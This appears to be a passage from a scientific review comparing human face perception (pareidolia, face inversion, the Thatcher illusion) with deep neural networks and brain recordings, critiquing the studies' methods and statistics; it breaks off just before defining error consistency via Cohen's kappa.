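Schyns, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework*, describe how experimenters told human observers that half of a set of noise images contained a hidden face, although none did. The experimenters then computed a classification image from the answers, as Sekuler and colleagues did with real faces. *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception* also used pure noise and inferred a basic template of eyes, nose and mouth.

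The method is limited by the number of weights it must estimate, which is 1,376 for an image of 32 by 43 pixels, plus about 946,000 more if pairs of pixels matter in combination. The observers were also trying to find a face, so the result may partly show what they imagined a face would look like.

In *Faces in Places*, 't Hart, Abresch and Einhäuser (2011) studied image patches that a program had mistaken for faces. The program, the Viola-Jones detector, has been used in many digital cameras and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. The average of 50 of these false alarms looked faintly like a face, while the average of 50 patches the program had rejected did not. People then saw a false alarm and a rejected patch side by side for 20 milliseconds and were asked to look towards the face. They looked towards the false alarm 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent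 expected by chance, which suggests that people and the program use some of the same simple features to detect faces.

Other participants pressed a button instead and chose the false alarm 51.8 per cent of the time, not significantly above chance. The researchers concluded that only a fast, pre-attentive process in people makes the same errors as the program. This conclusion seems too strong, because the button results varied so much between people that the two groups did not clearly differ.

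### Why a loose threshold can be sensible

A detector with a high rate of false alarms may have a loose threshold, or it may be bad at telling faces from other things. Researchers therefore measure sensitivity, which is how far apart the scores for faces and non-faces are, separately from bias towards one answer. *Flowers in the Attic* did this for people looking for either a face or a flower in noise. They were more sensitive to flowers, but in one experiment they had a stronger bias towards reporting a face when there wasn't one than a flower when there wasn't one.

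Whether such a bias is sensible depends on what each error costs. Suppose non-faces score 0 on average and faces score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is then

$$c = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(\frac{P(\text{no face})}{P(\text{face})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

If one place in ten contains a face and both errors are equally harmful, the best threshold is 2.1. The detector then misses 54 per cent of faces and raises false alarms at about 2 per cent of the other places. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold falls to −0.2. The detector then misses only 1.4 per cent of faces but raises false alarms at 58 per cent of the other places.

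For an animal, missing a predator could easily be that much worse than glancing twice at a tree stump. A second stage that quickly checks each detection would make false alarms even less harmful. Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, point out that detection and recognition have competing requirements, since detection benefits from high sensitivity and recognition needs precise tuning. Like the explanation of the motion illusions, this one needs independent evidence, here about how harmful the errors are.

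### Why don't people see faces everywhere?

A loose threshold might seem to predict faces in every patch of gravel. Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, offer a simple model of when illusory faces are most likely. Suppose a face needs one feature of the right kind in each of four regions (two eyes, a nose and a mouth) and no features of the three wrong kinds there. If each kind of feature occurs at random, on average $\lambda$ times per region, the chance that one region fits is $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ for the right feature times $e^{-3\lambda}$ for the absence of the others. For all four regions,

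$$P = \left(\lambda e^{-4\lambda}\right)^4 = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}$$

The share of locations that look like a face is highest at $\lambda = 1/4$, at about one in 14,000. It falls to one in 360,000 at $\lambda = 0.05$, where there are too few features, and to one in nine million at $\lambda = 1$, where there is too much clutter.

The researchers tested the prediction of a peak by showing people noise images with different amounts of fine detail and asking how many faces they saw. People reported the most faces at an intermediate level of detail, and face detectors that the researchers had trained further also detected the most at an intermediate level. This supports the general idea, but not this model in particular, because a quite different model that Hamilton and colleagues also built, which compares the whole image with a template, predicts a peak too.

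### Illusory faces in the human brain

Wardle and colleagues tested whether illusory faces come from a fast response to visual features or from a slower reinterpretation of the object. They recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity while 22 people looked at 96 photographs, split equally between human faces, objects with an illusory face, and similar objects without one. The participants only had to judge which way each picture was tilted, so they weren't searching for faces.

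A classifier trained on the recordings was best at telling the illusory faces from the matched objects at about 160 milliseconds. Its accuracy for real faces also had an early peak at that time. A slower reinterpretation should have produced a later peak, so these results favour a fast response.

Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, reanalysed the recordings. At each moment they measured how similar the brain's responses were for every pair of photographs. They compared these similarities with two idealised patterns, one in which illusory faces resemble real faces rather than objects, and one in which they resemble objects rather than real faces. The correlation with the face pattern peaked at 165 milliseconds and the correlation with the object pattern at 255.

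The illusory faces were therefore most face-like at 165 milliseconds, but the object pattern still fitted better then, as it did from 130 milliseconds onwards. Both peak correlations were small, at 0.08 for the face pattern and 0.20 for the object pattern.

Wardle and colleagues interpret the change as the brain quickly resolving a detection error. But they note that people still see the face well after the first quarter of a second, so the later activity, whatever it reflects, doesn't remove the illusion.

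Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, measured brain activity more directly, using electrodes implanted in 44 people with epilepsy. The patients saw six pictures a second, and every sixth one was a face-like object, so a response that repeated once a second had to come from a difference between the face-like objects and the other pictures. Of the recording sites that responded selectively to face-like objects, 89 per cent also responded selectively to human faces, though the responses to objects were much weaker. Responses to both kinds of picture began early, which is evidence against the idea that feedback from higher regions creates the illusion. But each site picks up the activity of many cells, so the overlap doesn't show that the same cells respond to both, or what in the pictures they respond to.

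### What do face cells respond to?

Face cells are neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects, and many researchers think they underlie face perception. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024), Sharma, Vinken and colleagues recorded from sites containing face cells in eight macaque monkeys. The sites responded more to objects with illusory faces than to matched objects without them.

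The researchers then cut pictures into quarters. The quarters containing the "eyes", shown one at a time, produced 75 per cent of the cells' original preference in one brain region and 78 per cent in another. Most of the preference should have disappeared if the cells were responding because the whole arrangement looked like a face. The "eyes" might be two egg yolks or two holes in a belt, which look like eyes only when the rest of the "face" is present. When people rated how easily they could see a face, the same quarters produced only 15.5 per cent of the original effect.

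When the researchers moved the eye quarters to other positions, the preference was still 67 per cent of the original in one region and 81 per cent in the other. This weakens the idea that each cell compares the image with a fixed template of a whole face, because a template that adds up evidence pixel by pixel would respond to an isolated eye, but only in the right place.

How face-like people found a picture also explained at most about 2 per cent of the variation in the cells' responses to different illusory faces. So face cells can prefer pictures with illusory faces without responding to what makes people see a face in them.

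People do seem to need the arrangement. Shuffling the quarters reduced their average rating from 7.2 to 1.8 out of 10. Those who said they never mentally reassembled the pieces rated shuffled faces about as low as ordinary objects.

At least two explanations could reconcile these results. A later stage in the brain may combine the parts that face cells detect, or monkeys may not see illusory faces as people do. Monkeys look longer at objects with illusory faces, but they also tend to look at small round things, so this is weak evidence that they experience the illusion. Recording from people while they view shuffled and isolated parts would help test these explanations, and Sharma and colleagues suggest a test of this kind.

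### Which training produces pareidolia?

Gupta and Dobs used networks to ask why a visual system would make this error at all. They suspected that it comes from learning both to identify individual faces and to categorise objects. They compared five convolutional networks of one design, VGG16, which differed only in their training:

- The dual-task network learned 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object.
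- Another learned only the people.
- Another learned only the kinds of object.
- Another learned the kinds of object, with every face labelled simply "face".
- The last learned the people, with every object labelled simply "object".

None of the five networks was trained on illusory faces. The researchers first compared how each network and the human brain represented the 96 photographs. The three networks that had learned to categorise objects matched the brain recordings better, with peak correlations of 0.13 to 0.14, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for the other two. Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, also learning to identify faces did not improve the match.

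They next looked at which parts of an object made each network classify it as a face. For this they gave every network a new final layer with two answers, "face" and "object", and retrained its last few layers on 1,000 pictures of each. They then made attribution maps, which show which image regions most affected a network's answer. Their method was occlusion, which covers one small patch of the image at a time and measures how the score changes:

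$$A_{\text{face}}(\text{patch}) = S_{\text{face}}(\text{original image}) - S_{\text{face}}(\text{image with the patch covered})$$

If covering a bottle cap with a patch lowers a network's score for "face" from 0.8 to 0.5, the cap gets an attribution of +0.3. If covering it raises the score, the attribution is negative. Sliding the patch across the whole image gives a map of these attributions.

Finally, the researchers outlined the "eyes", the "mouth" and the whole "face" by hand in the 32 pictures with illusory faces. The table shows what proportion of each area had a positive attribution for the answer "face".

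| Training | Eyes | Mouth | Whole face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify people and categorise objects | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Identify people only | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Categorise objects only | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Categorise objects and detect faces | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Identify people and detect objects | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

A region that supports "face" usually counts against "object", so a value near 0.5 shows little preference. Only the dual-task network relied on the eyes, which earlier work suggests matter most to people. Gupta and Dobs conclude that human-like pareidolia may be a by-product of learning both tasks.

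Four of the five networks in the table used the mouth to a similar extent, so the claim that only one used face-like features is too broad. The measure shows how much of an area had a positive effect, not how large the effect was, so a score of 0.72 for the eyes doesn't mean that they supplied 72 per cent of the evidence. Because only one network was trained in each way, some of the differences between networks might be due to chance variation in training.

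Covering part of an image (occlusion) can also cause a network to make mistakes, because the patch adds edges and may make the image unlike anything in the network's training. Occlusion changes only the image, so confirming which parts of the network use information from the eyes would require a further step.

The paper urges caution about the comparison with the brain. The overall correlations reflect all 96 photographs, including differences among real faces that are unrelated to pareidolia. When the researchers isolated the part that came from illusory faces resembling real ones, the dual-task network ranked first, but its peak share of the variation was only 0.0021, against 0.0018 for the network trained only on objects. Matching the pictures for brightness and other simple properties also reduced the similarity between illusory and real faces in the networks.

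The macaque study complicates the claim about eyes. Sharma and colleagues predicted the responses of face cells from the features of a network trained only to categorise objects. They fitted the predictions using only pictures without real or illusory faces, yet the predicted preference for illusory faces still came mostly from the quarters of the picture containing the "eyes". A network can therefore learn features that respond to such parts without learning to identify people. Learning both to categorise objects and to identify people may instead affect how much weight those features get when the network classifies something as a face or not.

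### Do ordinary face detectors see these faces?

Hamilton and colleagues collected about 5,000 photographs of objects in which people see faces, and marked where each face was. They used this dataset, Faces in Things, to test RetinaFace, a leading face detector. They measured average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the marked faces with few wrong detections.

The researchers tested two versions of the detector, built on different networks. They gave each extra training on human faces, animal faces or illusory faces, then tested it on illusory faces that were not in its training data.

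| Extra training | MobileNet version | ResNet50 version |
|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |

Average precision measures performance across many thresholds, so a strict threshold alone can't explain the low scores in the first row. The detector's template must also differ from whatever people use.

Training on animal faces helped more than blurring the training pictures or adding noise to them. Hamilton and colleagues report that it closed about half the gap between training on human faces and training on illusory ones, which is right for the ResNet50 version, but the figure for the MobileNet version is 29 per cent. They suggest that people see illusory faces partly because humans evolved to detect animals as well as each other. Their experiment shows that a more varied set of faces can broaden a detector's template,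 but not that animals broadened the human one. Cartoon faces might have worked as well.

The dataset also exaggerates the gap between people and machines, because it contains only pictures in which people had already seen a face and so leaves out objects that fool a detector but not a person. The sample that 't Hart and colleagues used had the opposite bias, since they started from the detector's errors. A fair comparison would show people and detectors the same random sample of objects and count the false alarms of both.

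### Does the answer depend on the face-like arrangement?

A network can also label something a face for reasons unrelated to any template. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) tested six general vision models for this, most of which connect images with text. They cut out the face-like regions from the Faces in Things dataset and had the models classify each one as a human, animal, cartoon or alien face, or none of these. For 400 regions that people had not read as human, they also tested a piece of background, the same region with its tiles shuffled, and a plain patch of its average colour. The table shows how often four of the models chose the label "human".

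| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column, but only LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" less often when the arrangement was removed. Qwen2-VL gave the same answer when it received no image, so its false alarms are weak evidence of what it sees. SmolVLM made few false alarms, but nearly all of them depended on the arrangement, so they are better evidence of something like a template. These are small, older models, so the rates may not apply to the best current ones.

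The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Chen and colleagues listed only the category names, without describing them as kinds of face, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 11 per cent of the face-like regions and 17 per cent of the backgrounds. A stricter threshold would make "human" answers rarer for both, but it should not make them more common for backgrounds than for face-like regions. The wording must therefore have changed which evidence the model used, as well as how much of it the model needed.

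## Do networks trained on faces make the same mistakes?

A network can't report that a face looks grotesque, so researchers test for the Thatcher illusion by restating it as a claim about distances between representations. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) did this for the illusion and twelve other effects from psychology and neuroscience in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*.

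### The Thatcher index

A layer of a network shows the human pattern if its representations of a normal face and the Thatcherised version are further apart when both faces are upright than when both are upside down. The Thatcher index measures this:

$$T = \frac{d_{\text{upright}} - d_{\text{inverted}}}{d_{\text{upright}} + d_{\text{inverted}}}$$

If the distance is 6 for the upright pair and 4 for the upside-down pair, the index is (6 − 4)/(6 + 4), or 0.2. Dividing by the sum removes the scale, so a layer with distances of 600 and 400 also gets 0.2. A negative index means the reverse of the human illusion.

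The index is exactly zero for raw pixels, because turning two pictures upside down moves their pixels without changing the differences between the pictures. A nonzero index must come from the network's processing.

Jacob and colleagues Thatcherised photographs of 20 people and used them to compare three VGG-16 networks. One had random weights, one was trained to sort objects into 1,000 categories, and the third, VGG-Face, was trained to identify people. The untrained network showed no Thatcher effect. In the object-trained network, the index of the effect became positive in the later convolutional layers but was slightly negative in the last two layers. In VGG-Face, the index rose steadily through the layers and stayed high.

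The network's design alone therefore doesn't produce the Thatcher effect, and training on faces produces a much larger effect than training on objects. The paper's abstract lists it among the effects that appear after object training. That is generous, because the researchers count an effect as present only if it appears in the last layer, and four of the five object-trained designs they tested didn't show it there.

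A high index also doesn't show that VGG-Face treats flipped eyes and mouths specially. *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tian, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in one late layer, the average correlation between VGG-Face's representations of two different people was 0.27 when their faces were upright and 0.84 when they were upside down. If the network barely separates upside-down faces, almost any change to a face should move its representation less when the face is upside down. Adding glasses might give as high an index as flipping the eyes. A good control would be a change that people notice equally well either way up, such as making the eyes lighter and the lips darker.

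Jacob and colleagues tested the other twelve effects only in untrained and object-trained networks. All five object-trained designs represented left–right mirror images as more alike than up–down ones, as people see them. They were also sensitive to relative rather than absolute differences in line length. None treated three-dimensional shape or partly hidden objects as people do. People notice the overall shape of a pattern before its details. The untrained network shared this preference, but training on objects reversed it.

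### Which training produces the inversion effect?

Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, asked why human face perception has its characteristic weaknesses. They looked for two of these weaknesses in convolutional networks with different training: the face inversion effect and the other-race effect (lower accuracy with faces of races that the viewer has seen less of). Networks trained to identify people showed both effects, and networks trained to categorise objects showed neither.

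The most useful comparison was with a network trained to categorise objects and detect faces, with as much exposure to faces as the identity network. It didn't show the effects either. So exposure to many upright faces was not enough, and the network had to learn to tell them apart.

The researchers also trained a network to tell cars apart, and it did worse when the cars were upside down. Networks trained on upside-down faces did worse with upright ones. These results support the view that the inversion effect in people is a side effect of becoming good at telling apart things that share a layout and a usual orientation. They also fit the large inversion effect that Diamond and Carey found in dog experts. This explanation is mainly at Marr's computational level, since it leaves out the steps that lead to the error.

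In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) studied how the effects grow with training. They trained 1,224 networks on pictures of White adults, varying the number of people from 2 to 1,000 and the number of pictures of each person from 1 to 300. They scored each network by the chance that it would rate two pictures of the same person as more alike than two pictures of different people, so guessing gives 0.5.

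With fewer than 10 training pictures, the networks scored 0.016 higher on White faces than on Asian ones, which was not a significant difference. The gap grew to 0.073 with 10 to 99 pictures and 0.175 with 10,000 or more. A similar gap developed between adults' faces and babies' faces. As training increased, scores for upright faces kept improving while scores for upside-down ones levelled off at a low value. Children's inversion effect also grows mainly because they get better with upright faces.

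This shows that experience can be enough in a network, but in people evolution might also contribute. Guy and colleagues cite the case of Claudio, the man born with his head rotated back, as showing that experience can reverse the usual advantage for upright faces. But he was not clearly better at detecting or matching faces in either orientation. If he had mostly seen upright faces, as Duchaine and colleagues believed, his case is some evidence against explaining the advantage in people by experience alone.

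### Can training on objects be enough?

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, found a face inversion effect in networks that had learned only about objects. They took five networks trained on pictures with human faces blurred, and retrained only the last layer of each to answer "face" or "object". Turning 300 new faces upside down lowered accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the network, but accuracy on objects did not fall. In a second experiment, most of the networks still showed the effect when their training pictures included no animals, so animal faces can't fully explain it.

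Tian and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of object-trained networks, but got the opposite result. Their networks had to name 30 people and 30 individual cups. Turning the pictures upside down reduced the accuracy of two object-trained networks by similar amounts for faces and cups. Networks with the same two designs that had first learned to recognise people lost significantly more accuracy on faces than on cups, so the design of the network doesn't explain the difference.

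In *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption*, Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham (2023) started with a network trained on 500 kinds of inanimate object and retrained all of its layers, separately for objects, bird species, individual people and individual birds. They used the distance between representations to judge whether two pictures belonged to the same class. The object-trained network showed no inversion effect for faces.

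| Study | What the researchers retrained | Question at test | Face inversion effect after object training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, first two experiments | Last layer | Is this a face or an object? | Yes |
| Tian and colleagues | Last layer | Which person or cup is this? | No |
| Yovel and colleagues | All layers | Do these two pictures show the same person? | No |

The main reason for the disagreement is probably that the tests used different tasks. The human effect is about identifying people, whereas the first two experiments by Zhao and colleagues tested detection. When the only choices are "face" and "object", a network labels anything that doesn't look enough like a face as an object. Turning a picture upside down probably makes it less like the upright faces in the training set, so the network can mislabel an inverted face as an object but will still label an inverted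 kettle correctly.

Some of the apparent inversion effect may be a general shift towards the answer "object". Consistent with this, four of the five networks in the first experiment classified upside-down objects slightly more accurately than upright ones, by up to 3.8 points, though the gain was significant in only two. The cups make a fairer comparison because a network has to tell each cup from 29 others, as it does with the people.

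In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues retrained the last layer to recognise 1,000 people, and they conclude that features learned from objects can support identification too. This is compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding that their object-trained networks named people and cups about as accurately overall as VGG-Face did (65 and 69 per cent, compared with 68). A network that can identify faces need not be especially bad at upside-down ones.

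The amount of retraining also matters. Before the test, the last layer of Zhao and colleagues' "object-trained" networks had been trained on almost 13,000 pictures of faces, whereas Yovel and colleagues' object network had no training on faces.

### Does the network treat upside-down faces as objects?

Tian and colleagues also examined VGG-Face's errors and found that it labelled 83 per cent of upside-down faces as cups. AlexNet, a network trained on objects, often confused one person with another but classified 99.7 per cent of upside-down faces as people. Two of VGG-Face's last three layers represented upside-down faces much more like cups than like upright faces. The researchers conclude that a system specialised for faces represents upside-down faces as objects, which matches a long-standing proposal about people.

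The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because the proposal for people is that a separate system for recognising objects takes over. VGG-Face had no such system, since it had learned nothing about objects before its last layer was retrained. Its representations of different cups were also nearly identical in the earliest of those three layers (a correlation of 0.94). Upside-down faces may have ended up among the cups because neither activates the features that separate one upright face from another. In the last layer, upside-down faces correlated slightly more with upright faces (0.21) than with cups (−0.05).

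Many researchers have taken a large inversion effect for dogs in dog experts, or birds in bird experts, as a sign that people recognise both those animals and faces with one general mechanism for expertise. In experiments that bear on this argument, Yovel and colleagues trained networks on 30 people or 30 individual birds, with 100 pictures of each. The inversion effects for faces and individual birds were about equally large, but each appeared only in the network trained on that category. Networks trained on objects or bird species had much smaller effects for the kinds of pictures they were trained on.

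So two separate, specialised systems can produce matching inversion effects. But each network learned only one kind of picture in its final training, which made it likely to specialise, whereas a bird expert has learned to identify both people and birds with one brain. Training a single network to do both would show whether it develops separate parts for them or uses the same ones.

### Spacing and features

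According to the configural account, people are especially sensitive to the spacing of features in an upright face. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) tested whether two face-trained networks are similarly sensitive. They edited photographs of 48 women by moving the eyes closer together or further apart, moving the mouth up or down, or replacing the eyes or mouth with another woman's. They compared opposite versions of each face, such as one with a raised mouth and one with a lowered mouth.

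Changing the spacing altered both networks' representations more than changing the features did, especially when the researchers moved the mouth. The two networks had very different designs, but their results for individual pairs of pictures correlated at 0.92.

Part of this difference came from the pictures themselves, because changing the spacing altered the pixels more than changing the features did. But the gap between spacing and feature changes was wider in the networks than in the pixels, so the networks did emphasise spacing. Strehle and colleagues also claim that the networks strengthened the effect of spacing while leaving the effect of features unchanged. That is harder to establish, because pixel distances and distances between representations have different scales.

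The comparison also depends on how big the changes were. An experimenter adjusted the spacing until the difference was just noticeable, whereas the replacement eyes and mouths differed as much as the two women's did. All the faces were upright, so the experiment didn't test whether turning them upside down would impair the perception of spacing more than that of features. People may also depend less on exact distances than these networks do, since people still recognise celebrities in pictures squashed to a quarter of their width. Testing the networks on squashed pictures would be a simple way to check this.

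In *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, Strehle and Tong (2025) say the evidence is mixed on how sensitive face-trained networks are to face shape. Their own results suggest a human-like reliance on shape.

### Negatives and two-tone faces

Networks can also err in the same direction as people but to a different degree. Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, tested how well people and two face-trained networks identified ten celebrities in blurred photographs, two-tone "Mooney" pictures (where every point is black or white), and negatives of both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

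| Picture | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Blurred negative | 69.8 | 24.2 |
| Two-tone | 76.2 | 37.5 |
| Two-tone negative | 53.1 | 18.0 |

With ordinary blurred pictures there was almost nothing between them. Reversing the contrast cost people 27 percentage points and the networks 73.

One possible reason for such a large loss is the way units work. Suppose brightness is measured from mid-grey, and a filter's weighted sum for some patch of a face is 3, so the unit outputs 3. In a negative the sum becomes −3, and the unit outputs zero. Units that were active switch off, and others become active instead. The information may survive, but it reaches later layers through connections that weren't trained on faces in that form. The networks in this experiment, AlexNet and VGG19, are both more than ten years old, and newer ones with more varied training may do better.

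### A possible cause in the brain's map of the image

All the explanations so far attribute the inversion effect to what a system has learned. Cottrell, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Explanation of the Inverted Face Effect*, think that part of it comes from the way the first visual area of the cortex lays out the image. That layout is roughly log-polar. A point at distance $r$ and angle $\theta$ from where the person is looking goes to the position

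$$(\log r,\; \theta)$$

Doubling a face's size adds $\log 2$ to every first coordinate, which shifts its image on the map sideways. Rotating the face adds the same angle to every second coordinate, which shifts the image up or down. A convolutional network that receives such a map can handle both changes fairly well because it applies the same filters everywhere.

But the map has a top and a bottom edge. Cottrell explains in *The Model 2.0* that whatever slides off one edge reappears at the other. If the angles run from −90 to 270 degrees and a viewer looks at a point between the eyes, a little left of centre, the mouth might be at −75 degrees, the right-hand eye at 10 and the left-hand eye at 150. Turning the face over adds 180 to each. The mouth moves to 105 and the right-hand eye to 190, but the left-hand eye would be at 330, past the edge, so it reappears at −30. From bottom to top, the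 order was mouth, right-hand eye, left-hand eye. It is now left-hand eye, mouth, right-hand eye.

When a face is turned upside down, each feature keeps its shape on the log-polar map and only its neighbours change. Cottrell and colleagues use this to solve a puzzle in the usual account, which says that people rely on separate features instead when a face is upside down. The puzzle is that the features are upside down too, and people have little practice with upside-down eyes and mouths. On the log-polar map the features aren't upside down, so the viewer can still use them.

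In *Visual Expertise Explains Image Inversion Effects*, Gahl, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) built the idea into a convolutional network. They blurred each picture towards its edges, as the eye does, then converted it to log-polar form and trained the network on the result. They trained a second network of the same design on ordinary pictures. Both networks learned to identify 4 people at first and eventually 128.

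In both networks, turning images upside down impaired face recognition more as the number of people grew. It also impaired recognition of faces more than houses, and houses more than other objects, as in Yin's experiment. Gahl and colleagues attribute the errors to a different cause in each network. In the log-polar network, inversion rearranges the features. In the standard network, it leaves their arrangement intact, but the network cannot handle such a large rotation. Since both networks produce the same order of faces, houses and objects, that order barely helps to decide between the two explanations.

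Turning faces upside down harms the standard network more than the log-polar network. The standard network identified only about 4 per cent of upside-down faces, where guessing among 128 people would give 0.8 per cent. Cottrell and colleagues report that the log-polar network recognised 50 per cent of familiar faces upside down, and they argue that standard networks fail far more than people do. People retain some ability with upside-down faces, so the log-polar network is closer to them in that respect. Judging how close would require knowing how well people name the same 128 familiar faces upside down, but most human experiments test memory or matching instead.

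The map alone did not reproduce the inversion effect for strangers' faces, the kind Yin used. In *Re-Modeling the Inverted Face Effect for Unfamiliar Faces*, Cottrell and Kapoor (2025) had the model store a noisy copy of its representation of each new face and later compare test faces with these copies. The model made few errors in either orientation. It showed an inversion effect only after they trained one layer to pull its activity towards patterns typical of upright faces. So for strangers' faces, the model also needs a learned preference for upright faces, similar to the one in the accounts it was meant to improve on.

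It has a similar difficulty with the Thatcher illusion. Turning a normal face and its Thatcherised version upside down moves both across the map by the same amount, so the distance between them doesn't change. The Thatcher index on the map is therefore zero, as it is for pixels, and the illusion must arise in later stages.

The single map is also a simplification. Each half of the visual field goes to the opposite side of the brain, which adds a second break directly above where the person is looking. In either version, how much turning a face impairs recognition should depend on where the viewer looks. With the single map in the example above, a quarter turn anticlockwise keeps the eyes and mouth in their original order, while a quarter turn clockwise moves the mouth from the bottom of the map to the top. If people did clearly worse after one turn than the other, and the difference reversed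 when they looked to the right of centre, that would be good evidence for the map, because practice with upright faces would not obviously explain this pattern.

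## Does sharing an illusion mean sharing a mechanism?

Two systems can make the same error for different reasons. Turning pictures upside down harmed face recognition more than house recognition in both of the networks that Gahl and colleagues built, although it rearranged the features in only one of them. Systems that rely on the same cue can also make different errors, perhaps because one has a stricter threshold or because random noise makes them fail on different images.

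Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, borrow an example from Guest and Martin in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one, despite having no gears. Two clocks can also share an error without sharing a mechanism. If someone sets both ten minutes fast, they will be wrong in the same way whatever drives them. An error that depends on the mechanism, such as a mechanical clock slowing down as its spring unwinds, would be more useful evidence.

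### Prediction and controlled experiments

Bowers and colleagues dispute the common claim that neural networks are the best models of human vision. Researchers often support that claim with benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour over large sets of images. These images differ in many ways at once, so a high score doesn't show which image properties produced it. For example, a network that relies on texture can predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape if the two cues agree. Some of Brain-Score's data come from experiments that separated such properties, for instance by comparing photographs with line drawings, but the benchmark averages the results across conditions.

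Bowers and colleagues want researchers to rely on controlled experiments that change a chosen property of the image to test a specific hypothesis. They also say that networks account for almost no results from psychological research. That claim now looks too strong for faces, since networks trained to identify people show both the face inversion effect and the other-race effect. But their main argument applies to these results too, because finding an inversion effect in both networks and people doesn't show that they lose the same information when a face is upside down.

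In a published reply to their article in 2023, James DiCarlo and colleagues argued that a scientific understanding of vision requires both models that can take actual images as input and a common scheme for evaluating them. This argument has some force in face perception, where verbal theories such as the configural account often don't predict how people will respond to a particular picture. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. If so, the success or failure of one network is not evidence for or against all networks. Neither reply gives a reason to avoid controlled experiments.

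Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *MindSet*, a group that includes Bowers, turned the criticism into a toolbox of images for testing networks on 30 psychological findings, including the Thatcher illusion. They tried nine of the experiments on 15 networks, most of which score highly on Brain-Score. The results were mixed:

- Most of the networks showed the Jastrow illusion, in which the lower of two identical stacked arcs looks longer. However, some of their size estimates were about ten times the true size.
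- Evidence for the Ebbinghaus illusion was mixed, and the networks consistently failed to show the Müller-Lyer illusion.
- The networks treated partly hidden shapes somewhat as people do, which the older networks tested by Jacob and colleagues did not.
- They were much worse than people at recognising objects from altered drawings that require the viewer to extract a shape.

There are reasons to be cautious about these successes. For each network, Biscione and colleagues reported the layer with the largest effect, and a network with many layers may well have one that shows a difference by chance. They also found that some of the matches with people did not hold in more detailed analyses. For the size illusions, they had to train a small extra network, called a decoder, to estimate sizes from a layer's activations. An error in the estimate could come from the decoder instead of the network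 under test.

The absence of the Müller-Lyer illusion in the networks doesn't necessarily count against them. On Gregory's account, people see the illusion because their visual system misapplies a correction that adjusts apparent size for distance. A network trained to label objects doesn't have to estimate their size, so it may have no such correction. A better test of Gregory's account would be to train a network to estimate size or depth in ordinary scenes and then test it on the figure.

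### Which illusions should a model share?

Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, doubt that illusions are yet good tests of a model. They argue that, for most illusions, nobody knows whether the effect is an important part of how vision works or a quirk that a model can leave out. Some illusions also don't deceive everybody, and a person's susceptibility to one illusion poorly predicts their susceptibility to another, even a similar one. Studies of networks conflict too, with some networks showing classic brightness illusions but not others, and different networks showing the reverse.

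Some researchers prefer to test models on crowding, the difficulty of recognising an object when other objects are close to it. Crowding happens constantly in everyday vision, so a good model should reproduce it. A model should also reproduce uncrowding, in which adding still more objects makes the first one easier to recognise again. Many networks fail this test because they pool information from neighbouring places, so extra objects can only dilute the signal. Adding an explicit stage that separates objects can fix the problem. Researchers therefore learned from this failure what the networks lacked, which they would not have learned from a list of shared illusions.

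Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest treating networks as a different species and studying how they differ from people, as a biologist might compare the eyes of two animals. One lesson so far is that a system can recognise objects well without first separating them from their surroundings. Vision scientists had long debated whether that step was necessary.

Researchers who take this approach still need to explain illusions. If a network does not show the Thatcher illusion, they need to know why people see it to work out which difference between the two systems matters. Variation between people is a reason to test models against individuals as well as averages, but it doesn't make an illusion that nearly everyone sees less informative.

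### Error consistency

Researchers can also compare systems without choosing an illusion, by checking whether they fail on the same images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call this error consistency. The difficulty is that two fairly accurate systems will often be right together by chance. If system $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ and system $j$ with probability $p_j$, and their errors are unrelated, the share of images on which they are both right or both wrong should be

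$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Error consistency compares this with the share actually observed, $c_{\text{obs}}$, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

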